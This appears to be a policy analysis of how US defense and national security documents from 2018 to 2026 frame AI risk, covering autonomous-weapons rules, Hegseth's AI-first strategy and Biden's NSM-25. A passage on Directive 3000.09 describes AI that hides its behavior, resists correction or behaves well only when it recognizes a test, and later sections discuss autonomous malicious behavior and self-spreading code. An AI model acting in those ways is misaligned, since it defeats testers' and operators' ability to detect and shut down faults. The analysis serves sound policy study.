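The Pentagon published the third strategy on 23 January 2026. It mentions AI only in a passage on arms production, where the Pentagon promised to adopt "new advances in technology, like artificial intelligence (AI)" and to clear away outdated rules. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told reporters that AI appears "for factories, not warfighting", according to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026). The passage names no danger from AI or from falling behind in it,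 so it counts as a passage without a risk. A reader who saw the outdated rules as obstacles to AI could call it a race passage.

DefenseScoop also found that the word "technology" occurs once in the 2026 strategy, while the 2022 strategy mentions technology in some form more than 70 times and the 2018 one more than 20 times. Pettyjohn argued that silence about technology "cedes the innovation race", because the strategy is supposed to drive investment. Her criticism fits the defense strategy but not the Pentagon as a whole, which two weeks earlier had issued a separate AI strategy that calls military AI a race several times. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes the defense strategy as "in effect, a second policy document" that repeats the President's security strategy and does not explain how to carry it out.

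The sections on China contain no warning about Chinese AI. Extracts reprinted in *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength Projections* (2026) show that the Pentagon emphasized the speed, scale and quality of China's military buildup. It also wanted more contact between the two militaries to avoid clashes. Such contact could help if a Chinese or American autonomous system fired by mistake, but the Pentagon did not mention this.

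### The AI strategies of 2018 and 2023

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The summary uses three of the four frames. It warns that a military slow to adopt AI would be left with obsolete systems (race), and that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, some of it in ways that raised human rights concerns (adversary). One of its five main lines of work is leadership in military ethics and AI safety, under which the Pentagon promised to fund research into making AI more robust, reliable and secure, and into better ways of testing it (own-system hazard, because the unreliable AI would be the Pentagon's).

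The Pentagon publicly acknowledged that its own AI could fail, four years before the 2023 threat assessment mentioned dangerous outcomes from AI without blaming an enemy. It had a practical reason, because a commander who sends troops out with a new weapon needs to know how often it fails.

The 2023 strategy, which also covers data and analytics, is mostly about adopting AI faster so that commanders can make better decisions than their opponents. It shows the Pentagon's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the base and responsible AI at the top. One of its goals is to remove policy barriers, so the 2026 campaign against them had a precedent under Biden, but the 2023 goal also included stronger governance.

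### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The most detailed rules are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at a particular aircraft, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Neither kind has to use AI.

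The central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up the ambiguity. The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and letting the weapon find the targets itself. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

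Instead of banning weapons, the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous ones twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
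| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon stops, or asks the operator, if it cannot stay within the intended time and area | Operators understand the weapon's limits and can switch its functions off |
| Failures | The design minimizes them; plans for testing exist | Realistic tests are complete; someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
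| Correction | | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

Several kinds of weapon can skip these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defenses that protect bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard from sudden or massed attacks. These defenses qualify only if they target objects such as missiles, not people. A defense against fifty incoming missiles may have to fire faster than an operator can approve each shot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

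### Which failures count

The directive defines failure as a loss of intended function or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". It lists human error, malfunctions, coding errors and lost communications as possible causes, along with hacking, jamming, decoys and other enemy action. This definition therefore covers both the adversary and own-system hazard frames. A drone that attacks the wrong building has failed whether the cause was bad software or a Russian jammer.

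The most important failure is an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. The Pentagon wants to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels", but says this does not require it to stop attacking altogether.

These definitions are broad enough to include some cases of misalignment. Suppose that developers train a drone in simulation to destroy air defense radars, and it learns to attack anything that emits a strong signal. In the field, it destroys a civilian weather radar. The software has no coding error and the drone is doing what it learned to do, but its commander did not intend the attack, so the directive counts it as an unintended engagement, whatever the cause.

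The directive is much less suited to a system that hides its behavior or resists correction. None of the causes it lists resembles that, although the Pentagon does not present the list as complete. The closest requirement is that tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which the directive repeats, also require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. The testing requirement assumes that a weapon behaves in tests much as it will in war, which would be false of a model that could recognize a test and behave well only during it. Deactivation depends on a working off switch, which operators would no longer have after losing control of a system.

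The directive does not apply to autonomous tools for operations in cyberspace, to unarmed vehicles, or to any system that is not a weapon. This excludes an AI agent that breaks into an enemy network and a chatbot that helps staff officers plan a campaign. Large language models are more likely to do these jobs than to steer a missile, so the Pentagon's best-developed rules on unintended behavior do not cover many of the systems to which AI safety research applies most directly.

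### An overdue update

In NSPM-11, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. If so, Congress probably knows, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive.

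People have disagreed about what the update should do. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input. They pointed to the timing of the order and the Pentagon's recent use of AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

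The directive requires rigorous tests to show that AI in weapons is robust, but it has no such requirement for AI outside weapons. NOTUS also reported that the directive does not cover testing protocols for AI, which is therefore only partly right.

Congress may settle some of these questions. In the same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on legislation. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

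The rules will soon matter more because the Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for the command on 30 September, and it would combine the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal schedule under which the command would begin operating by October 2027.

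### Nuclear decisions

The Pentagon made its firmest promise about human control in the Nuclear Posture Review, which it published with its defense strategy in October 2022. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The promise goes further than the rule on conventional weapons, which requires "appropriate" judgment that can be exercised well before an attack. A human in the loop must take part in the action itself. The promise also covers the information that reaches the President. Software may sort satellite data, but a person has to take part in any step critical to the decision. The promise doesn't specify how much that person must understand. An officer who passes on an AI system's warning of a missile launch without the time or means to check it would technically be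 in the loop.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a defense act signed the next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the President's nuclear decisions requires human action. The 2026 defense strategy promises a "robust and modern nuclear deterrent", but it mentions AI only in connection with factories, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the commitment to human control.

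### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the whole Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). His six-page memorandum has classified annexes, so the public text is not the complete strategy.

Hegseth started seven projects, each with one leader who reports progress every month. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the Department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American AI models.

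Almost everything in the strategy has a deadline.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 30 days (8 February 2026) | Each military department, command and agency picks at least three AI projects of its own and hands over its data catalogs; each service chief and combatant commander appoints an AI lead |
| 60 days (10 March) | Each part of the Department submits a plan for hiring and training AI staff |
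| 90 days (9 April) | The chief digital and AI office sets tests of model "objectivity" for use in buying AI |
| 180 days (8 July) | Contracts for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use" |
| Six months | The seven projects hold their first demonstrations |
| Continuing | Troops get the latest AI models within 30 days of public release |

The contract clause was at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

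The strategy treats many existing checks as "blockers", including "test and evaluation and certification", security approvals, contracting and hiring. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University, which trains Air Force officers, quoted him as saying that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

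Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. But the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive its senior reviews, and the strategy does not explain which rule prevails. The board cannot waive the law of war or the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons programs.

### Tallies for January 2026

The table covers the public text of the two documents that the Pentagon issued that month.

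| | Defense strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs and bullets that mention AI | 1 | 26 |
| Adversary | 0 | 2 |
| Race | 0 | 9 |
| Own-system hazard | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier | 0 | 1 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 0 | 0 |
| No risk named | 1 | 15 |

The race frame is by far the most common, and the fifteen passages that describe no risk are mostly instructions to adopt AI faster. Both adversary passages are one-line descriptions of projects for fighting opponents who use AI. The supplier passage is an instruction to the Department to use models free from "usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications.

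Hegseth mentioned two hazards from the Department's own AI systems. In the same paragraph as the supplier passage, he banned models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Such tuning is a fault in the AI itself, although he presented it as a political problem rather than a safety one. The second hazard is imperfect alignment, and Hegseth wanted the Department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

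In AI safety research, imperfect alignment would mean some degree of misalignment. On that reading, Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, acknowledged misalignment as a risk of the Department's own systems and told his staff to accept it. But he did not define the term, and elsewhere in the strategy he used related words for agreement between policies, as when he wrote that the strategy was "aligned with" the AI Action Plan. He may have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. On either reading, he put speed first. The technical reading seems more likely, since the sentence is about the risks of adopting AI, but the own-system total would fall to one if the other reading is correct.

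### Is slowness the greater risk?

The Pentagon's case starts with competition. Hegseth expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future, and commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model is already behind. An opponent who finds targets and makes decisions faster could win the opening battles of a war, and good test results would not reverse those losses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also said that the Department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University.

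The strategy also treats using AI as a way to find its faults. It calls for giving AI to operators, collecting feedback "within days not years" and updating quickly, because "failure accelerates learning". This approach has some merit, since testers cannot reproduce everything that happens in a war, and troops in Ukraine have improved their drones through constant use.

Counter-drone defense is probably the Pentagon's best example of the risk of delay. If officials spend months certifying software that can stop attack drones, soldiers may die at a base that lacks it. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying these defenses alongside the risk of using them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is more careful than declaring in advance that one risk is greater.

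The January strategy does not estimate either risk. It also applies the same ranking to everything from office software to the kill chain, although errors in the kill chain do far more harm. Learning from failure requires noticing failures, but Hegseth mostly ordered measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and did not ask for error rates or a count of near misses.

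Failures are hard to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The best-known military case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defense batteries with crews at the controls shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to decide, and a missile they failed to stop could have killed many people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

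In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 directive, and the researcher Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were ordinary adults and no lives were at stake, so the results may not apply to trained soldiers. If they do, giving chatbots to three million people could leave many of them with just enough knowledge of AI to trust it too much.

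The 30-day rule for new models could make this worse. Directive 3000.09 requires operators to learn a weapon's limits and requires new tests after major changes. An officer using a planning assistant that those rules don't cover might spend weeks learning where it makes mistakes, and then the Department might replace it with a model that makes different ones. The newer model might also make fewer mistakes, and the Department would have to measure errors to tell which effect is larger.

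Annett and Giordano argue that the rapid adoption of commercial models is a broader change, "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". An AI system that ranks targets can shape a decision even if an officer formally makes it. This is a weakness in both the Pentagon's traditional safeguards and the new strategy, because "human judgment" protects civilians only if the person has the time, information and confidence to disagree with the system.

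The researchers' reply is therefore a stronger argument for training, testing and recording errors than for waiting. Slow adoption does not cure automation bias, and the Patriot had been in service for almost two decades by 2003. The Pentagon weakens its position most by listing testing among the obstacles in its strategy, because testing is how it would find out whether the risks of imperfect systems are as small as Hegseth assumes. The September memorandum on drone defenses still has some of this imbalance. According to ExecutiveGov, officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, but its account mentions no such duty for officials who approve one.

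## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

NSM-25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, treats tests and clear rules as ways to get AI into use sooner. More than a year later, Hegseth took the opposite view and listed testing among the obstacles to military AI. The memorandum also describes harm from the government's own AI in more detail than any of the threat assessments or national strategies.

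### Origins and aims

Biden had requested the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.8 of that order gave two senior advisers 270 days to send him a draft with two main parts. One had to guide the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with specific practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. The other had to direct action against foreign governments and others who might use AI to threaten the United States or its allies.

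Section 4.8 does not mention staying ahead of rivals. That theme was added during drafting. Biden signed the memorandum about three months after the draft was due.

The memorandum has three aims:

- The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- The government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards.
- The government must keep building a stable international framework for governing AI.

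The White House set thirty deadlines for these aims, all counted from the day of signing. The table shows those most relevant to AI risk.

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (23 November 2024) | Defense Department and ODNI | Set up a working group on buying AI |
| 45 days (8 December 2024) | Chief AI officers of eleven agencies | Form a group to coordinate policy |
| 90 days (22 January 2025) | National Security Council staff and ODNI | Review whether intelligence priorities cover foreign threats to American AI |
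| 120 days (21 February 2025) | NSA | Be able to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities |
| 120 days | Energy Department | Seek the ability to test models for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | AISI | Seek tests of at least two frontier models; issue guidance to developers |
| 180 days | ODNI | List the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain |
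| 210 days (22 May 2025) | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | AISI; Energy Department | Send the President the first yearly reports on model tests |
| 540 days (17 April 2026) | White House science office and others | Issue guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

The first two deadlines in the table were the only ones in the memorandum that fell before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, pointed out that most of the work would be left to the next administration.

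### What "AI safety" meant

The memorandum defines AI safety as the mechanisms that reduce harm from the "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". The definition also covers the systems built around the models and the ways people use them.

Of the five causes, only the first, malicious use, requires a hostile person. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a nerve agent is using it maliciously. A clerk who relies on a translation program to decide whether an asylum seeker is lying has misapplied it, but may mean well. An AI security agent that closes every alert without reading any is an example of unintended behavior.

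The definition therefore covers accidents and misalignment as well as misuse, although the memorandum never uses the word "misalignment". It would usually cover loss of control too, because few developers intend to build a system they cannot stop. The White House defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage.

The tasks that follow from this definition are narrower than the definition itself. AISI had 180 days to write guidance for developers on at least five topics. Three are measuring whether a model could help make weapons or automate cyberattacks, dealing with harassment and impersonation, and preventing "malicious or improper use". The other two, testing whether safety measures work and managing risk from a model's design to its release, are broad enough to include accidents. None of the five is specifically about unintended behavior.

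### What AISI had to test

The White House gave AISI four abilities to look for in frontier models before their release, along with any other risks AISI identified. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

- help people carry out cyberattacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

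In the first two cases, a person uses the model to do harm. The third is harder to classify because the model might do harm with or without being asked. A criminal might tell an AI agent to rob a bank's customers and leave it to work out how, or the agent might start stealing when its owner had asked for something else. The memorandum covers both, but a test of ability cannot distinguish between them. If testers tell an agent to break into a simulated company network and it succeeds, they learn that it can hack when asked. To learn whether it would hack without being asked, they would need to give it a harmless instruction and an opportunity to misbehave.

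The fourth ability matters because it could defeat the safeguards on a single model. A developer can train its model to refuse to write computer viruses, but that safeguard fails if the model can build and launch another model that writes them. The memorandum limits this test to building and launching models with the dangerous abilities listed before it, so a model that was only good at AI research would not clearly fail.

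AISI had to seek the testing "subject to private sector cooperation", and developers could refuse. If AISI found a problem, it had to tell the developer, the national security advisor and other agencies, and it could recommend a fix before release. It had no power to delay the release or to publish a warning over the company's objection.

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for AISI, which had already secured voluntary testing agreements with companies. When a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make such commitments binding, another official answered that work with Congress on regulation was continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the commitments the government could make itself.

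Alongside AISI's testing, the NSA had to run classified tests for hacking risks, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days of the memorandum and within 30 days of receiving the model. It had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can change how a model behaves. Fine-tuning matters because someone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, could use it to strip out the model's refusals.

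AISI had instructions to look for autonomous malicious behavior, but it was not responsible for evaluating AI that agencies might use for national security, including military and intelligence systems. Each agency had to evaluate the systems it was considering, under rules in a separate framework.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Section 4.2 of the memorandum lists nine risks from agencies' development and use of AI. They are physical harm, invasion of privacy, discrimination, operators who don't understand a system's limits, poor documentation, weak accountability, leaks of training data, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation by foreign states and other malicious actors. The list describes ordinary software and office failures well, but it omits the risk that an AI system pursues its own aims or resists being switched off.

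The companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), turns these concerns into rules. It bans nine uses of AI and presumes that seven others are "high impact", so an agency may go ahead with them only under minimum safeguards. The table groups the main ones by subject.

| Subject | Banned | Presumed high impact |
|---|---|---|
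| Tracking people | Targeting or tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional or other legal rights | Identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
| Judging people | Unlawful discrimination; inferring religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometrics alone | Labeling someone a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat |
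| Emotions | Inferring a person's emotional state, except for lawful reasons such as the health of consenting staff | |
| Speech and legal rights | Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | |
| Immigration | Letting AI make the final decision on someone's status or entry | Letting AI strongly influence that decision |
| Intelligence reports | Issuing analysis based only on AI without a clear warning | Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis |
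| War | Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight; removing people from nuclear decisions | |
| Dangerous materials | | Handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials or data that could unintentionally become weapons |
| Malicious software | | Using software that lets AI rewrite code without oversight, spread by itself or damage infrastructure |

The seventh high-impact category covers activities on an existing list for civilian agencies when they occur in the United States or affect US persons or immigration. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

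The bans apply to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they prohibit. An agency that built software to disadvantage a religious group would violate them. If the software did so by accident, only the minimum safeguards would apply, and the framework would treat the harm as a fault to find and correct.

The entry on malicious software comes closest to describing a loss of control. It covers government cyber weapons that can rewrite their own code and spread without a person in charge. Such a weapon could reach computers its operators never meant to attack, and they might be unable to call it back. The White House acknowledged this danger in the entry, which refers to "unintended performance or operation", but agencies could still use such software if they followed the safeguards.

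The safeguards are easier to follow in an example. Suppose that an intelligence agency wants software that watches its employees' computers and flags possible spies:

1. Before using it, the agency must write an assessment of the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the software could fail, and show that AI suits the job better than the alternatives.
2. It must test the software in realistic conditions. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, it should not use the software.
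3. Where practicable, reviewers who did not help to develop the software must evaluate it.
4. The agency must look for bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
5. It must train its security officers on the software's limits and on the danger of trusting it too much, and make specific people accountable for decisions.
6. Afterward, it must keep monitoring the software and give staff a way to report problems.

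If an employee lost access to classified information partly because of an AI flag, the agency would normally have to tell them that AI had played a role, as far as the law allowed. It would also have to offer a human review where practicable.

The agency's chief AI officer could also waive any of the safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, by finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the risks to safety or civil liberties or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security advisor within three days. The Pentagon and the DNI had to publish the total number of waivers every year, though not what they were for.

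### The frames side by side

At the start of section 3 of the memorandum, the White House set out to expand American advantages in AI, protect the industry from foreign spies and manage "risks to AI safety, security, and trustworthiness". The memorandum covers these three aims in consecutive sections.

The tally covers the 35 lettered paragraphs in sections 1 to 6 of the memorandum that mention AI and set out policy. It leaves out the nested task lists because a single assignment there can take up eight items. The nine risks from section 4.2 appear in a separate column.

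| | Policy paragraphs | List of nine risks |
|---|---|---|
| Units that mention AI | 35 | 9 |
| Adversary | 4 | 2 |
| Race | 13 | 0 |
| Own-system hazard | 2 | 8 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 10 | 0 |
| No risk named | 13 | 0 |

Race is the most common frame in the policy paragraphs, but ten paragraphs describe a hazard or misuse without specifying whose system is involved. The own-system total is two. It would be eight if it included the six paragraphs in which the White House promised to respect rights or use safeguards without naming any harm. The adversary total leaves out the classified annex, which an official on the press call said "primarily addresses adversary threats".

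Deadlines are a better guide to what the White House expected agencies to do.

| Part of the memorandum | Main concern | Deadlines | Who had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1: promoting American AI | Race | 4 | White House economic and security advisers, Energy Department |
| 3.2: protecting it from foreign spies | Adversary | 2 | National Security Council staff, ODNI |
| 3.3: managing risks | Misuse and accidents | 13 | AISI, NSA, Energy Department, National Science Foundation and others |
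| 4.1: adopting AI | Mostly no risk named | 4 | Defense Department, ODNI and others |
| 4.2: governing agencies' own use | Own-system hazard | 2 | NSA director, departments using AI in national security systems |
| 5: international rules | Misuse | 1 | State Department |
| 6: coordination and reports | No risk named | 4 | Chief AI officers and agency heads |

The section on managing risks has more than three times as many deadlines as any other part. Nine of its thirteen concern hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so most of this work was about people misusing AI or about dangerous materials. One of the other four includes the autonomy tests. The memorandum set only two deadlines for agencies' own use of AI, but the framework added more. It gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board if they lacked them, and 180 days to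 start following the safeguards.

The memorandum specified no sum of money for its tasks and made them all "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they depended on Congress for funding. At the launch, Biden's national security advisor said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) that federal spending on non-defense research had fallen significantly that year, and that the administration still had to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements.

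Sullivan was more definite about theft, saying the memorandum made foreign threats to the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", which would bring more staff and resources. The public text orders only a review of intelligence priorities, with recommendations due within 90 days. The annex may contain the stronger instruction.

### What agencies carried out

The memorandum's clearest public result came within four weeks, when AISI formed the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as carrying out the approach the memorandum directed. AISI chaired the group, and its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National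 Institutes of Health.

The task force's members were to develop new tests and probe models for dangers together. The announcement mentions nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It does not mention autonomous behavior, although the list is open-ended. One of the task force's stated purposes is to prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation.

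The task force continued under the new administration. According to NIST, it had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, under AISI's successor, CAISI. But NIST's announcement does not list any completed tests, so it does not establish whether AISI tested two models by April 2025 or sent the President its first yearly report that July. The test results and the report would have gone to officials, and the memorandum did not require AISI to publish either, so the public might not know whether AISI met these deadlines.

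Much of the policy around the memorandum was gone before its deadlines arrived. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The order contained some of the definitions the memorandum used, and AISI's guidance was supposed to build on guidelines issued under it.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that another order that month directed officials to end all the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI. NSM-25 nevertheless stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months, until Trump replaced it in June 2026. All of its initial deadlines had passed by then.

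It is harder to tell how far agencies followed the framework during that time. The yearly waiver totals would have been the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the framework's bans and safeguards and criticizes the new memorandum for having no equivalent, but it cites neither these totals nor any agency's compliance record.

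### Would the rules slow agencies down?

Some readers worried that the rules would hold the United States back. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* that adversaries "will not respect guardrails and limits", so the guidance must keep the country from falling behind. The institute did not reject safeguards and wanted people to stay at the center of cybersecurity.

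A related worry was that agencies could not do so much at once. In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security compared the task to assembling a plane in flight.

Sullivan replied that "uncertainty breeds caution". He argued that officials who do not know whether a system is reliable or legal will put off using it, so tests and rules let them move faster. He compared this to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run at higher speeds. An official on the press call made the same argument about the list of banned uses, saying that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow.

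This is a plausible account of how cautious officials behave, but neither speaker offered evidence from the use of AI. The railroad comparison also works only if engineers know what makes a track safe. In October 2024, AISI was six months from its deadline to develop or recommend ways of measuring what AI systems could do. Without good tests, the safeguards could have produced paperwork and delay without giving officials much confidence in the systems. Hegseth's later approach carries the opposite risk, that people will quickly adopt systems without knowing when they fail.

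On the press call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One cited a new AI Now Institute paper on the high error rates of commercial AI tools and asked about using them for national security. The officials answered that agencies must accredit such systems before use, that they would start with pilots, and that the framework would change as problems emerged.

### Were the safeguards too weak?

Civil liberties groups objected that the memorandum relied on agencies to police themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quotes a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the policy had "few substantive safeguards" and let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU also criticized its lack of independent oversight. Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy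 groups*, reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology shared the concern about self-policing.

The framework partly addresses these concerns. Agencies cannot waive the bans, and to waive the other rules they must give a written reason, report the waiver promptly to the White House and review it every year. Civil liberties and privacy officers also help with oversight and must file reports, which agencies should publish as far as secrecy permits.

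However, the critics have the better case on independence. The chief AI officer is supposed to both promote AI and manage its risks. The same person normally chairs the governance board and grants waivers, and the framework lists the officer as someone who could carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system. An officer under pressure to deploy a program could therefore legally promote it, evaluate it and exempt it from requirements.

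An article in the legal publication Just Security, which treated the framework as forthcoming, proposed that a group led by the National Security Council review high-impact uses, much as agencies reportedly review targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. It also proposed a high bar for waivers. The framework set conditions for waivers but let each agency decide whether to grant them. Central review of every program might have been slow, but it would have been practical for a few, such as self-spreading malicious software.

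The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, raised a different objection, that the tests were voluntary. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), it urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". The officials' answer about working with Congress was fair in that the memorandum gives orders to agencies, not companies. But it doesn't resolve the objection, because a developer with a worrying model would have the most reason to decline a test.

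### Was it too focused on rivalry?

Commentators agreed that the memorandum was partly about competition but disagreed about the value of competing. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro 2024) welcomed the memorandum as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the analyst Hanna Dohmen wrote that part of the motivation was to keep rivals like China from exploiting AI. The Future of Life Institute warned that a lack of cooperation would make it harder to build the international framework the memorandum called for.

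Sullivan's speech supports the concern about emphasis. He warned that the United States could have the best AI models and still lose if its competitors deployed theirs faster. He also defended cooperation, noting that American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks and that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations.

The public text of the memorandum does not name China. It gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international AI rules, including guidance on dealing with competitors. That was the only deadline in the section on international governance, compared with four for promoting American AI and thirteen for managing its risks. This makes the criticism more convincing as a complaint about neglected diplomacy than as a claim that competition crowded out safety work.

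## The 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's main early statement on AI, on 23 July 2025. Fewer than half of its policy areas fit the title's framing of AI as a race, and a few deal with faults in AI systems that Americans build or use.

The plan came from Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after rescinding Biden's main order on AI. The order called for the United States to keep its dominance in AI. Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. In a White House release (2025), Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that the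 policy treats AI dominance as the foundation of American national security.

The plan has three parts, which the White House calls pillars:

- *Accelerate AI Innovation* covers regulation, research, and the use of AI by companies, civilian agencies and the armed forces.
- *Build American AI Infrastructure* covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity.
- *Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security* covers exports to allies, limits on exports to rivals, and dangerous uses of the most capable models.

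Under these headings the White House recommended about a hundred actions, most of them assigned to named agencies and none with a deadline.

### Thirty policy areas

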